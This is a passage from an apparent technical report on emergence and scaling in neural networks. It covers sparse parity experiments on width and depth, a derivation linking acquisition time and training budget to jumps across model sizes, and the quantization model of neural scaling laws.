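A larger network can also succeed with less data. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied sparse parities with a fixed set of training strings that the network reuses, whereas Barak and colleagues mostly drew fresh strings at every step. They start from the statistical-query limit, applied to gradient descent. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters takes $T$ steps, and each gradient has an error of up to $\tau$ that may take the worst possible form. About $m=1/\tau^2$ examples are enough for that precision, up to logarithms. To learn every possible parity with a probability above $\delta$, the network then needs roughly

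$$N\cdot T\cdot m\;>\;\frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

In principle, more of one resource can compensate for less of another, and accepting a lower chance of success reduces the resources needed. The inequality allows $T$ to fall in proportion as $N$ grows, but it gives only a lower bound. For $n=40$ and $k=3$, the right-hand side is below 5,000, so a network with a few thousand parameters can satisfy the inequality in a single step. In Barak and colleagues' width experiment, training time levelled off well above this bound.

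Edelman and colleagues then prove that some networks can learn from fewer examples if they are wider. Each neuron starts with weight 1 on $s$ randomly chosen positions out of $n$ and weight 0 on the rest. A neuron is lucky if its $s$ positions include all $k$ relevant ones, which has a probability of about $(s/n)^k$. Because the relevant positions only have to be found among $s$ candidates, a lucky neuron needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples, while a neuron with nonzero weights on all $n$ positions needs about $n^{k-1}$. With $n=1{,}000$, $k=4$ and $s=100$, about one neuron in ten thousand is lucky, and it needs a million examples instead of a billion, up to constants. A network with tens of thousands of neurons will probably have several lucky ones and can learn from a thousandth of the data. (The proof for the whole network requires $n^2$ times as many examples in both cases, though Edelman and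 colleagues note that truncating the gradients removes that factor.) The number of steps in the theorem depends on $k$ and the desired accuracy, but not on $n$.

Edelman and colleagues also ran about 200,000 training runs with ordinary methods. The strings had 50 to 300 bits, three or four of them relevant, the training sets had 100 to a million strings, and the networks were 10 to 100,000 neurons wide. Each setting had 50 runs of up to 100,000 steps, and a run succeeded if its error on new strings fell to 10% or less. At some dataset sizes, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as the network got wider, with all else equal. Wider networks also needed fewer steps, and greater width never lowered the success rate by more than chance would explain. More data, however, sometimes hurt. In some settings, runs succeeded at one dataset size, failed at a larger one and succeeded again at an even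 larger one. They do not explain this, but preliminary tests suggested that it depends on the amount of weight decay.

Networks that succeeded on the smallest datasets needed many more steps and showed grokking. A network counted as failing if it had not learned the parity within 100,000 steps. Even the narrowest network had 10 neurons, enough to compute a parity of three or four bits, so some of the failed networks probably needed more steps, while others may have had too little data to learn the parity however long they trained.

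To test whether lucky neurons are responsible for the learning, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons, each starting with two nonzero weights, on a parity with $n=50$ and $k=5$, using fresh strings. They then kept the five neurons with the largest trained weights, reset those to their original starting values and trained them alone. The five learned quickly, even with different random batches, while most groups of five neurons with new random starting weights did not. This is consistent with the odds. If a lucky neuron in this setting is one whose two starting positions are both relevant, as in their theory for even $k$, about 0.8% of neurons are lucky. A network of 100 then has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a random group of five has a 4% chance. In a transformer, attention heads might play a similar role.

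Something similar may happen on other tasks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that wider networks were more likely to find the faster of two directions out of the saddle at zero weights. Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks nearly always made fewer errors on 16 real spreadsheet-style datasets, especially with little data. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and they measured error after a fixed 100 epochs, so the results don't show how the acquisition time changed.

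Edelman and colleagues' results are compatible with the levelling off in Barak and colleagues' experiment. With fresh strings at every step, an average neuron eventually gets enough examples, and a lucky one only finishes somewhat sooner. With a small fixed dataset, an average neuron may never get a clear enough signal, so the network learns only if it has lucky neurons. The starting weights matter too, because neurons that start with a few nonzero weights differ much more from one another than neurons that start with random weights on every position. In Edelman and colleagues' runs, sparse starting weights helped wide networks succeed more often, learn from less data and learn faster.

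Singh and colleagues measured a network's effective width, the number of distinct directions its neurons provide, rather than its number of neurons. They trained networks on a 10-bit parity with three relevant positions, varying the starting scale and the amount of weight decay. As effective width increased, the shortest time to fit the training strings fell nearly in inverse proportion. The shortest time to reach a low error on new strings fell at first but then rose, because very wide networks generalised late.

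### Sizes at which training never succeeds

The other relationships assume that the network can compute the answer at all. One way to compute a parity is to add up the relevant bits. The sum takes $k+1$ values, from $-k$ to $k$ in steps of 2, and the label flips at each step, so the output has to zigzag as the sum grows. Each ReLU neuron can add one bend to the zigzag. Barak and colleagues give a minimum width of $k$ neurons, both for ReLU networks and for networks with the activation $z^k$. Below that, full accuracy is impossible and $T^*$ is infinite. The minimum depends on the activation function, since a single neuron with a sine activation can compute a parity of any number of bits.

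A network below the minimum size can still learn something. In the width experiment, networks with one or two neurons could not compute a three-bit parity, so Barak and colleagues counted them as finished when they reached 55% accuracy, which they did in finite time. That accuracy is useful because a known algorithm can recover all the relevant positions from any predictor that beats chance by a fixed margin. Whether a network is too small to learn a skill can therefore depend on the score that counts as having learned it.

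A two-layer network with the activation $z^2$ can't learn a parity of three or more bits to full accuracy, however wide it is, because it computes a polynomial of degree 2 in the input bits, and such a polynomial has no correlation with these parities. Each extra layer doubles the degree, so a network with $L$ layers can compute parities of up to $2^{L-1}$ bits. Barak and colleagues trained three-layer networks with two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, which gives 66 parameters for $n=30$. In every setting with a parity of up to four bits, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, and all runs on parities of five or more bits failed. A 66-parameter network can thus learn a four-bit parity that a two-layer network with the same activation and millions of parameters can't, so $T^*$ can't depend on $N$ alone when the number of layers also changes.

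The minimum size can also depend on how the network trains. In one theoretical regime for very wide networks, the hidden-layer weights barely move, so training only adjusts the output weights on fixed features. Barak and colleagues show that such a network needs on the order of $n^k$ features to fit every parity, unless its output weights become very large. If the hidden layer can learn, $k$ neurons are enough.

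A network large enough to compute a parity may still not learn it reliably. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks with exactly $k$ neurons learned only with batches of at least 16 examples, while wider ones also learned from one example at a time. According to Singh and colleagues, a network trained with noisy gradients needs far more effective width to find the relevant positions than to compute the answer once they are known. A network that has to learn many skills at once must also divide its neurons among them, so it may need to be much larger to learn any one skill than these experiments suggest.

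### What the experiments varied

The studies of training time and width used different data, optimisers and definitions of success.

| Experiment | Size varied | Training examples | Optimiser | What counted as learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, width | 1 to 3 million neurons | Fresh, 128 per step | Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | Full accuracy (55% below $k$ neurons) |
| Boopathy and Fiete | Width multiplied by 1 to 100 | 100 to 50,000, reused | Gradient descent, 0.01; Adam, 0.001 | First improvement on guessing |
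| Edelman and colleagues | 10 to 100,000 neurons | 100 to 1 million, reused | Gradient descent, 0.1, with weight decay | At most 10% error on new strings |
| Barak and colleagues, depth | 2 to 4 layers | Fresh, 32 per step | Gradient descent, 0.01 | Full accuracy |

In the experiments with reused data, extra training steps add no new examples, so a lack of examples can stop a small network from learning even when it has steps left. With fresh data, every extra step also adds examples. A result about width from the reused-data experiments therefore may not apply to a model that reads each text only once.

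Each of the experiments on width used a single learning rate for networks of every size. Extra parameters can act like a higher learning rate, as in Boopathy and Fiete's theorem. If the shared rate was too low for the narrow networks, giving each width its own best rate would remove part of the wide networks' advantage. Edelman and colleagues chose their settings by minimising training time at a width of 10,000, which may have favoured wide networks. Barak and colleagues' fixed rate could have had the opposite effect if it was too high for their widest networks.

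Only Boopathy and Fiete compared optimisers. They found that the proportional rule held for gradient descent but not for Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers. Without Adam, Barak and colleagues could train their transformers on only a few small parity problems.

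## When a plateau in training becomes a jump across model sizes

A scaling curve contains only finished models, so the acquisition time $T^*(N)$ affects it only through how it compares with the training budget $T(N)$. The derivation below is this report's own. It combines a formula for how one skill grows during a run, from *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), with a simple assumption about how the acquisition time and the budget change with model size.

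### Where the two curves cross

A model has a skill at the end of training if

$$T(N) > T^*(N)$$

and lacks it otherwise. If the budget exceeds the acquisition time at every size in the series, all the models have the skill. If it falls short at every size, none do. The scaling curve is flat in both cases, even if every run contains a long plateau and an almost vertical improvement. A jump across scale appears only if the two curves cross somewhere between the smallest and the largest model, and it appears at the size where they cross.

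Suppose that a skill takes 50,000 steps to learn at every model size. If every model trains for 143,000 steps, as the Pythia models do, each run has a transition at step 50,000 and all the finished models have the skill. If they train for 40,000 steps, none of them do. Now suppose that the number of training steps increases with model size, from 10,000 for the smallest to 100,000 for the largest. The scaling curve then jumps at the size trained for 50,000 steps, even though size doesn't affect how many steps a model needs to learn the skill.

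The steepness of the jump depends on how quickly the skill improves within a run and on how quickly the ratio $T(N)/T^*(N)$ grows with model size.

### The improvement within a run

In Nam and colleagues' model, the strength of a skill is a product of two weights, $R=uv$, which training has to raise from a small starting value to 1. If a share $p$ of the training examples involve the skill, its contribution to the loss is $\tfrac{p}{2}(1-uv)^2$. Under gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$, each weight then changes in proportion to the other:

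$$\frac{du}{dt}=\eta p\,v\,(1-uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\eta p\,u\,(1-uv).$$

If the weights start out equal they stay equal, and the strength obeys

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=2\eta p\,R\,(1-R).$$

As in the disjoint-PolyNet, the growth is self-reinforcing at first, but here the factor $1-R$ slows it down near the end. The solution is a logistic curve, which reaches the strength $x$ at the time

$$t_x=\frac{1}{2\eta p}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{R_0}-1\right)+\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right],$$

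where $R_0$ is the strength at the start. For $R_0=1/1000$ and time in units of $1/(2\eta p)$, the skill reaches 10% of full strength at 4.71, half strength at 6.91 and 90% at 9.10. Going from 10% to 90% therefore multiplies the number of steps by

$$w=\frac{9.10}{4.71}\approx 1.93.$$

The learning rate and the share of examples cancel out of this ratio, so it depends only on the starting strength. A skill that starts at a hundredth of full strength has $w\approx 2.8$, and one that starts at a millionth has $w\approx 1.4$. A weaker start makes the plateau longer, so the improvement is shorter relative to it.

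Nam and colleagues compared the formula with a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons that had to learn five different parities, each with three relevant positions among 32. The network learned more slowly than the simple model because it first had to find the relevant positions. To correct for this, they slowed time in the formula by a factor of 22, a constant fitted to a network that learned a single parity. The corrected formula then predicted when the network would begin to learn each of the five parities. Slowing time leaves $w$ unchanged, but the network took longer than the formula predicts to reach full strength because its neurons finished at different times, so 1.93 is probably too low for this network.

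For other skills it is too high. In Barak and colleagues' idealised network for a four-bit parity with 100 positions per group, accuracy rose from 61% to 92% while the number of steps grew by less than 1%.

### From steps to size and compute

Suppose that the acquisition time falls with size as $N^{-a}$ and the budget grows as $N^{b}$. Take $T^*$ to be the time at which the skill reaches half strength, and suppose that models of different sizes follow the same curve once time is measured in units of $T^*$. The strength at the end of training then depends only on

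$$\frac{T(N)}{T^*(N)}\;\propto\;N^{a+b}.$$

The skill goes from 10% to 90% when this ratio grows by the factor $w$, which takes an increase in size by a factor of

$$w^{1/(a+b)}.$$

Compute is proportional to $N$ times the number of steps, and so to $N^{1+b}$ if the batch size is fixed. The same rise therefore takes an increase in compute by a factor of

$$w^{(1+b)/(a+b)}.$$

The table uses $w=1.93$.

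| Acquisition time | Training budget | Increase in size for a rise from 10% to 90% | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every size ($a=0$) | Same at every size ($b=0$) | No rise at any size | No rise at any size |
| Falls slowly ($a=0.2$) | Same at every size ($b=0$) | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Falls slowly ($a=0.2$) | Proportional to size ($b=1$) | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Inversely proportional to size ($a=1$) | Same at every size ($b=0$) | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

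When neither quantity depends on size, the scaling curve stays flat, even with a smaller $w$. When the acquisition time falls slowly with model size and every model gets the same budget, the curve rises gradually. If a model with 1 billion parameters ends training with the skill at 10% of its full strength, a model needs 27 billion parameters to reach 90%, although the same improvement within each run takes less than a doubling of the steps.

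The second and third rows describe the same skill, learned by the same models at the same speed. Only the training recipe differs, and changing it narrows the rise from a 27-fold range of model sizes to a 1.7-fold range. With a training budget proportional to size, even a skill whose acquisition time does not depend on size ($a=0$) would rise steeply, over a 1.9-fold increase in size and a 3.7-fold increase in compute. The larger models in such a series would have the skill only because they trained for longer.

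Recipes that use compute efficiently tend to have a large $b$. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) analysed a simplified network that trains only the output weights on fixed random features, and calculated how to divide a given amount of compute between size and steps. For one of the settings they simulated, their formula implies that the best budget grows as $N^{1.25}$. With $a=0.2$, a skill would then rise over a 1.6-fold increase in size.

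The exponent $a$ can also be negative. In Boopathy and Fiete's experiments with the Adam optimiser, the widest networks needed more epochs than narrower ones. Larger models still end training with a stronger skill as long as $a+b$ is positive. If $a+b$ is negative, the larger models lack a skill that the smaller ones have.

For several of the model families in Wei and colleagues' survey, $b$ is close to zero. The survey notes that many families use a fixed number of training examples for all sizes, which is consistent with the compute it lists. Dividing that compute by $6N$ gives about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 at 13 and 175 billion parameters, about 300 billion for Gopher at 7 and 280 billion, and about 780 billion for Google's PaLM at 62 and 540 billion. Growth in the number of training tokens therefore can't explain the jumps within these families. If a skill with a logistic curve and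 $w=1.93$ went from 10% to 90% between the two GPT-3 models, which differ 13-fold in size, $a$ would have to be at least 0.25. If $a$ is smaller, either the improvement within a run must be sharper than this logistic curve or the smaller model must be unable to learn the skill.

### Series with large gaps between sizes

The next table applies the formulas to a series of four models, each ten times the size of the one before. In every row, the smallest model trains for 40% of the time it would need to reach half strength, so it ends at 1.6% of full strength.

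| Exponents | Size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$, $b=0$ | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $a=0.2$, $b=0$ | 1.6% | 7% | 51% | 98% |
| $a=0.2$, $b=1$ | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $a=1$, $b=0$ | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the skill seems to switch on instantly between the first two models. The underlying curves are continuous, but they span only a 1.7-fold and a 1.9-fold increase in size, while the two models differ tenfold. The two rows are also indistinguishable, although a growing budget produces most of the jump in one and faster learning produces all of it in the other.

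A rise from 10% to 90% strength over a 1.9-fold increase in model size covers 29% of the distance on a logarithmic axis between two models that differ tenfold. If the rise is equally likely to begin anywhere on that axis, 71% of series with tenfold steps will have no model within it. For a 1.7-fold rise, the share is 76%. If each model is twice as large as the last, about 5% of series will miss a 1.9-fold rise, and the others will have only one model within it, too few to show its shape. Getting about three models into the rise takes steps of about 25% in size.

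### What the derivation assumes

The formulas assume that the training curves of models of different sizes match once time is rescaled. Boopathy and Fiete's theorem implies this with $a=1$, though only approximately. The assumption fails in Bordelon and colleagues' model, where a small network's loss settles at a level that depends on its size, so the gap between small and large networks grows during training. Rescaling time can't make a curve that levels off early match one that keeps falling. The formulas therefore apply only to skills that the smaller models would eventually learn fully.

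The curves also fail to match if the starting strength changes with model size, which could happen if wider networks start with smaller weights. Under the logistic formula, a skill that starts at one ten-thousandth of full strength takes a third longer to reach half strength than one that starts at one thousandth, and it has a smaller $w$.

A second assumption is that all models are trained with the same batch size, which is not true of Cerebras-GPT. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes language models trained with batch sizes from 4 to 512. Induction heads, the attention heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, appeared earlier when the batches were larger. The paper suggests that increasing the batch size stops having this effect once the gradient is precise enough.

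Counting tokens instead of steps mostly removes the effect of batch size. In Cerebras-GPT, steps grow roughly as $N^{0.57}$ and tokens as $N$. If a skill takes the same number of tokens to learn at every model size and batch size, then $a=0$ and $b=1$ in tokens. In steps, the larger batches make the acquisition time fall as $N^{-0.43}$, so $a=0.43$ and $b=0.57$. Since $a+b=1$ in both cases, the predicted increase in model size is the same. The formula for compute holds only in tokens, because the version in steps leaves out the growth in batch size.

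The learning-rate schedule also matters, because progress in the logistic formula depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Many recipes lower the learning rate to near zero along half a cosine wave. If the schedule ends at zero, the first half of the run contributes 82% of this sum and the last quarter only 2.5%, so a skill that is still weak after three quarters of the run will barely improve. If the schedule stretches to fit each model's budget, then at every size the sum is half of what a constant learning rate would give. This moves the crossing to a larger size but leaves both exponents unchanged. If the learning rate instead reached zero at the same step in every run, later steps would add nothing, and the real budget would be the same for every size.

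Finally, the derivation ignores differences between seeds and treats $T^*(N)$ as a single number.

### Jumps that need no plateau

A capacity-limited skill also produces a jump across model sizes, at the smallest size that can learn it. Larger models may improve at it steadily from the first training step, with no plateau. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that answering factual questions without looking anything up might require enough parameters to store the facts in compressed form.

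Nam and colleagues also solved a version of their model for unlimited training steps and data. A network has a fixed number of building blocks, each skill needs four of them, and the network completes one skill before starting the next. The last skill it starts gets the remaining blocks, and its final strength is the fraction of the four that it received. The fifth skill therefore appears only in networks with more than 16 blocks and is complete at 20. Its strength rises from 10% to 90% between 16.4 and 19.6 blocks, a 1.2-fold increase in size. This rise is steeper than any in the table of exponents, and it doesn't depend on the length of training.

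The prediction roughly matched the results for two-layer networks of different widths, where a block corresponds to one neuron. Results varied a lot between runs because a network sometimes used its neurons for a later skill without learning an earlier one.

Training time and capacity can also both limit models in the same series. The smallest models may be unable to learn a skill at all, while models a little above the minimum size could learn it but run out of training steps. The jump then appears above the minimum size, and longer training moves it down to the minimum but no further.

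### Training the smaller model longer

Researchers can test this directly by training the smaller model for longer. If it acquires the skill, it had lacked the skill because of too little training, not because of its size alone. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that larger datasets and longer training might give models of a fixed size more abilities.

The derivation gives an estimate of how much longer the run should be. Suppose that a model of size $rN$ learns a skill after $T^*(rN)$ steps. A model of size $N$ then needs

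$$T^*(N)=r^{a}\,T^*(rN)$$

steps. For a tenfold difference in size and $a=0.2$, that is 1.6 times as many steps as the larger model needed. For $a=1$ it is ten times as many, which uses the same compute. So if $a$ is at most 1, it is enough to give the smaller model as much compute as the larger model spent on the skill. If it still fails, either the skill is capacity-limited or the acquisition time rises faster than $1/N$ as models shrink, which may well happen just above the minimum size.

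How much longer the smaller model's run must be depends on the training budgets. Suppose $a=0.2$ and one model is ten times the size of the other. If the budget is proportional to size, the smaller model had only a tenth of the larger one's steps, and its run may have to be 16 times as long as before. If both models had the same number of steps, a run 1.6 times as long is enough.

The longer run should also start from scratch, with a learning-rate schedule that fits its new length. If it continued from the last checkpoint at a learning rate near zero, the model would barely learn, and a skill that only needed more training would look like one that needed a larger model.

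Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran something close to this test. They trained 28 language models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each from scratch and with its own cosine schedule. All 28 scored close to chance on MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and school-level mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. They also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and report that all three sizes scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose gradually.

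By that account, a model with 6 billion parameters was time-limited on these tests in runs of up to 500 billion tokens. Anyone who compared only these shorter runs with a much larger model could have concluded that 6 billion parameters were too few. The comparison between short and long runs isn't perfect, because the long runs' intermediate checkpoints were saved while the learning rate was still falling, whereas the short runs had completed their learning-rate schedules.

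*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports the opposite result in a test of networks of six widths, from 8 to 256, on a set of 32 tasks. At each width, the network learned some of the tasks within 100,000 steps, and its error on the others stayed near that of always predicting the average. When the runs were extended to a million steps, the networks retained the tasks they had learned, and their error on the rest did not begin to fall.

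Training a network ten times longer can't prove that it would never learn a task, but it can make slow learning an unlikely explanation. Suppose one network learned a task within 100,000 steps and another, half as wide, hadn't learned it after a million. If the task were time-limited, halving the width would have to multiply the acquisition time by more than ten. That requires $a>3.3$, far above the values between 0 and 1 that most experiments on width suggest.

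A network that still fails after longer training may be too small to compute the answer, or it may be large enough but training never finds the solution. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) identifies several tasks that appear hard for transformers to learn even though they can express a solution. Besides parity, these include checking whether brackets nested to any depth match, and following a chain of two or more lookups through earlier text. The paper also finds that large pretrained language models succeed on some tasks that small transformers trained from scratch fail on, and fail on some that the small transformers succeed on. A small transformer's failure on an isolated task is therefore weak evidence about language models.

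An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows a way to separate the two explanations. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict successive rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention towards the correct cells, it learned the task almost immediately. The transformer was therefore large enough to compute the answer, and it had failed because the right cells were hard to find in a long row. Biasing the attention doesn't show how long the transformer would need without help, or whether it would ever succeed. Researchers must also know the solution in advance, which they can for a synthetic task but rarely for a test such as MMLU.

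### Why a skill has no single threshold in compute

The compute that a model of size $N$ needs to learn the skill is proportional to $N^{1-a}$, which is the same for all sizes only if $a=1$. With $a=0.2$, a model 100 times larger needs about 40 times the compute. Unless $a=1$, a statement such as "the ability appears at $10^{22}$ operations" is therefore true only for a particular model size.

Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 100 billion tokens to learn a skill, and that $a=0.2$. One laboratory trains every model on 100 billion tokens, and another uses 20 tokens per parameter. The first sees the skill appear at 1 billion parameters and $6\times10^{20}$ operations, while the second sees it appear at 3.8 billion parameters and $1.8\times10^{21}$ operations, about three times the compute. Both results are correct, but they differ because the laboratories used different training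 recipes.

A model trained with more compute can even lack a skill that a model trained with less compute has. In the same example, a 300-million-parameter model learns the skill from 127 billion tokens, which takes $2.3\times10^{20}$ operations. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens uses eight times as much compute but doesn't learn the skill, because it would need 63 billion tokens.

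Published comparisons have the same ambiguity. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion score near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion scores above it. The PaLM model used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be due to better training data, with more code and more languages, and to differences in architecture. The PaLM model also trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3, according to the compute formula. If some of the 14 skills were time-limited in GPT-3, it would have learned them in a longer run.

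## Many skills of different frequency

The derivation in the previous section followed a single skill, but a language model learns a very large number of skills, and its loss on ordinary text averages over all of them. Kaplan and colleagues found no sudden drop in that loss, either during training or across model sizes, so if single skills do appear suddenly, they must appear at many different steps and sizes. The usual explanation is that some skills are more frequent in the training data than others, and a network learns the common ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the total loss.

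### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions. A prediction problem splits into discrete skills, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and scaling up only adds quanta from further down the list. Finally, the $k$-th most common quantum matters for a share

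$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its own predictions by the same amount. Let $L_\infty$ be the loss of a network that has learned every quantum. A network with only the first $n$ has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of the others:

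$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Every quantum still causes a sudden drop, but the drops soon become too small to see. The $k$-th quantum removes about $\alpha/k$ of the excess that remains. For $\alpha=0.6$, that is 6% for the tenth quantum and 0.6% for the hundredth.

To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues need to know how many quanta a network can learn with a given amount of each resource. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the $k$-th one takes about $k^{\alpha+1}$ steps. In $T$ steps the network therefore learns about $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and the excess loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. They assume that a network reusing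 a fixed training set needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum, which gives the same exponent for the number of examples.

In this model, a network must reach a minimum size to learn a given skill, and above that size the acquisition time doesn't depend on size (the case $a=0$ of the previous section). Michaud and colleagues list this as a limitation of the model, because larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

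### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues then built a dataset with this structure. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 sparse parity tasks, and the label is the parity of the three task bits assigned to that task. The task frequencies followed a power law, with the $k$th task's frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and $\alpha=0.4$, so the first task came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth.

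They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons for 200,000 steps on fresh batches of 20,000 examples. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then fell quickly. These drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly as a power law. Each parity also had a rough width below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded, but the average loss over all parities again followed a power law in width, though a noisier one.

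One dataset therefore produced both sudden transitions within a run and jumps across scale, and neither was visible in the total. Networks of every width trained for the same number of steps, so the width thresholds don't by themselves show that the narrow networks had too few neurons. Michaud and colleagues suggest that width may affect optimisation as well as capacity, because the exponent for width was smaller than $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and larger than $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was large.

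The number of steps needed to learn a parity also differed from the prediction, growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, so a parity ten times rarer took 6.5 times as many steps instead of ten. The total loss fell as $T^{-0.45}$, while the theory predicts $T^{-0.29}$. Putting 0.81 into the theory only changes its prediction to $T^{-0.35}$. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the theory assumes an endless list of parities, while the loss in the experiment has to reach zero once the network has learned all 500.

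### Evidence from language models

It is much harder to tell whether text has this structure. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Across the six smallest of the seven sizes they plotted, the mean loss fell as $N^{-0.083}$. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. If 0.083 is the value of $\alpha$ for text, then halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. With that value, the theory also predicts that the loss falls with the number of steps as $T^{-0.077}$. Within Pythia runs, they measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, so the loss fell more slowly than predicted, whereas on the parities it fell faster.

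If each token depended on one quantum, its loss plotted against model size would have a single sharp drop. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports some tokens like that and calls them monogenic, after traits controlled by a single gene. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. The paper calls these polygenic and suggests that several quanta, learned at different sizes, each help a little. That is possible, but any smooth curve can be described as a sum of enough small steps, so the polygenic tokens are no evidence for discrete skills. The monogenic tokens are weak evidence because, as the paper points out, a sharp drop on a single token could be noise when there is only one model per size. The distribution of losses over tokens also lacks the two peaks seen for the parities.

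They also tried to find the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient of the loss and grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that similar gradients mean the network uses the same parts. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If group size reflects frequency, then size plotted against rank should fall with a slope of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement agrees with the prediction, but it would also agree with values of $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. When they ran the method on the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

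Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. I think their language-model results don't settle that question, but the parity results show that skills learned suddenly *can* add up to a smooth loss curve.

### An exactly solvable version

The quantization model assumes that a network learns its skills one at a time and in order, but contains no training process that would make it do so. Nam and colleagues supplied one. Their model gives every skill it has room for its own pair of weights, $u_k$ and $v_k$, which grow as in the previous section. With $p_k=A\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $A$ makes the frequencies add up to 1, the strength $R_k=u_kv_k$ after $T$ steps is

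$$R_k(T)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{R_0}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_kT}}.$$

The number of steps $T$ appears only in the product $p_kT$, so all skills follow the same logistic curve, stretched in time by a factor of $k^{\alpha+1}$. The emergence time (the number of steps needed to reach any chosen strength) is therefore proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$. Each skill evolves independently of the others because every training example involves only one skill.

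Nam and colleagues tested the formula on five parities whose frequencies had $\alpha=0.6$. They also trained a transformer on five parities with $\alpha=0.9$, and the number of steps before a skill reached 5% of full strength grew as $k^{1.9}$, as the formula predicts.

This doesn't require the skills to appear strictly one after another. With a starting strength of one thousandth and $\alpha=0.6$, the first skill is 90% complete before the second reaches 10%. The third reaches 10% just before the second reaches 90%, and later skills overlap more, because the ratio between neighbouring emergence times shrinks towards 1 while the number of steps always grows 1.93-fold as a skill rises from 10% to 90%. When the hundredth skill is at half strength, 43 skills are between 10% and 90%. A smaller starting strength delays the overlap but doesn't prevent it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data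 Distribution* (2024), which extends the quantization model, likewise suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

Nam and colleagues derive how the loss falls when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. They define compute as $C=N\times T$. The last column below is the increase in each resource that halves the loss at $\alpha=0.6$.

| Scarce resource | Loss falls as | Exponent for $\alpha=0.6$ | Increase that halves the loss |
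|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | −0.375 | 6.3-fold |
| Training examples, reused | $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | −0.375 | 6.3-fold |
| Parameters | $N^{-\alpha}$ | −0.6 | 3.2-fold |
| Compute, split in the best way | $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$ | −0.23 | 20-fold |

These exponents match the quantization model's, but the derivation also gives the constant factors and the conditions under which each law holds. The law for steps assumes that the skills missing from the model contribute almost nothing to the loss, which requires an enormous model when $\alpha$ is small. In a simulation with 50,000 skills and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss visibly departed from the predicted power law. The departure would be larger at $\alpha$ near 0.08, which Michaud and colleagues estimate for text.

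### One skill on three axes

The table applies the model to five skills with $\alpha=0.6$. The neuron counts assume four hidden neurons per skill, as before.

| Skill | Share of examples | Steps needed, relative to skill 1 | Width over which the skill grows | Compute along the best path, relative to skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 0 to 4 neurons | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4 to 8 | 6.1 |
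| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 8 to 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12 to 16 | 37 |
| 5 | 5% | 13 | 16 to 20 | 66 |

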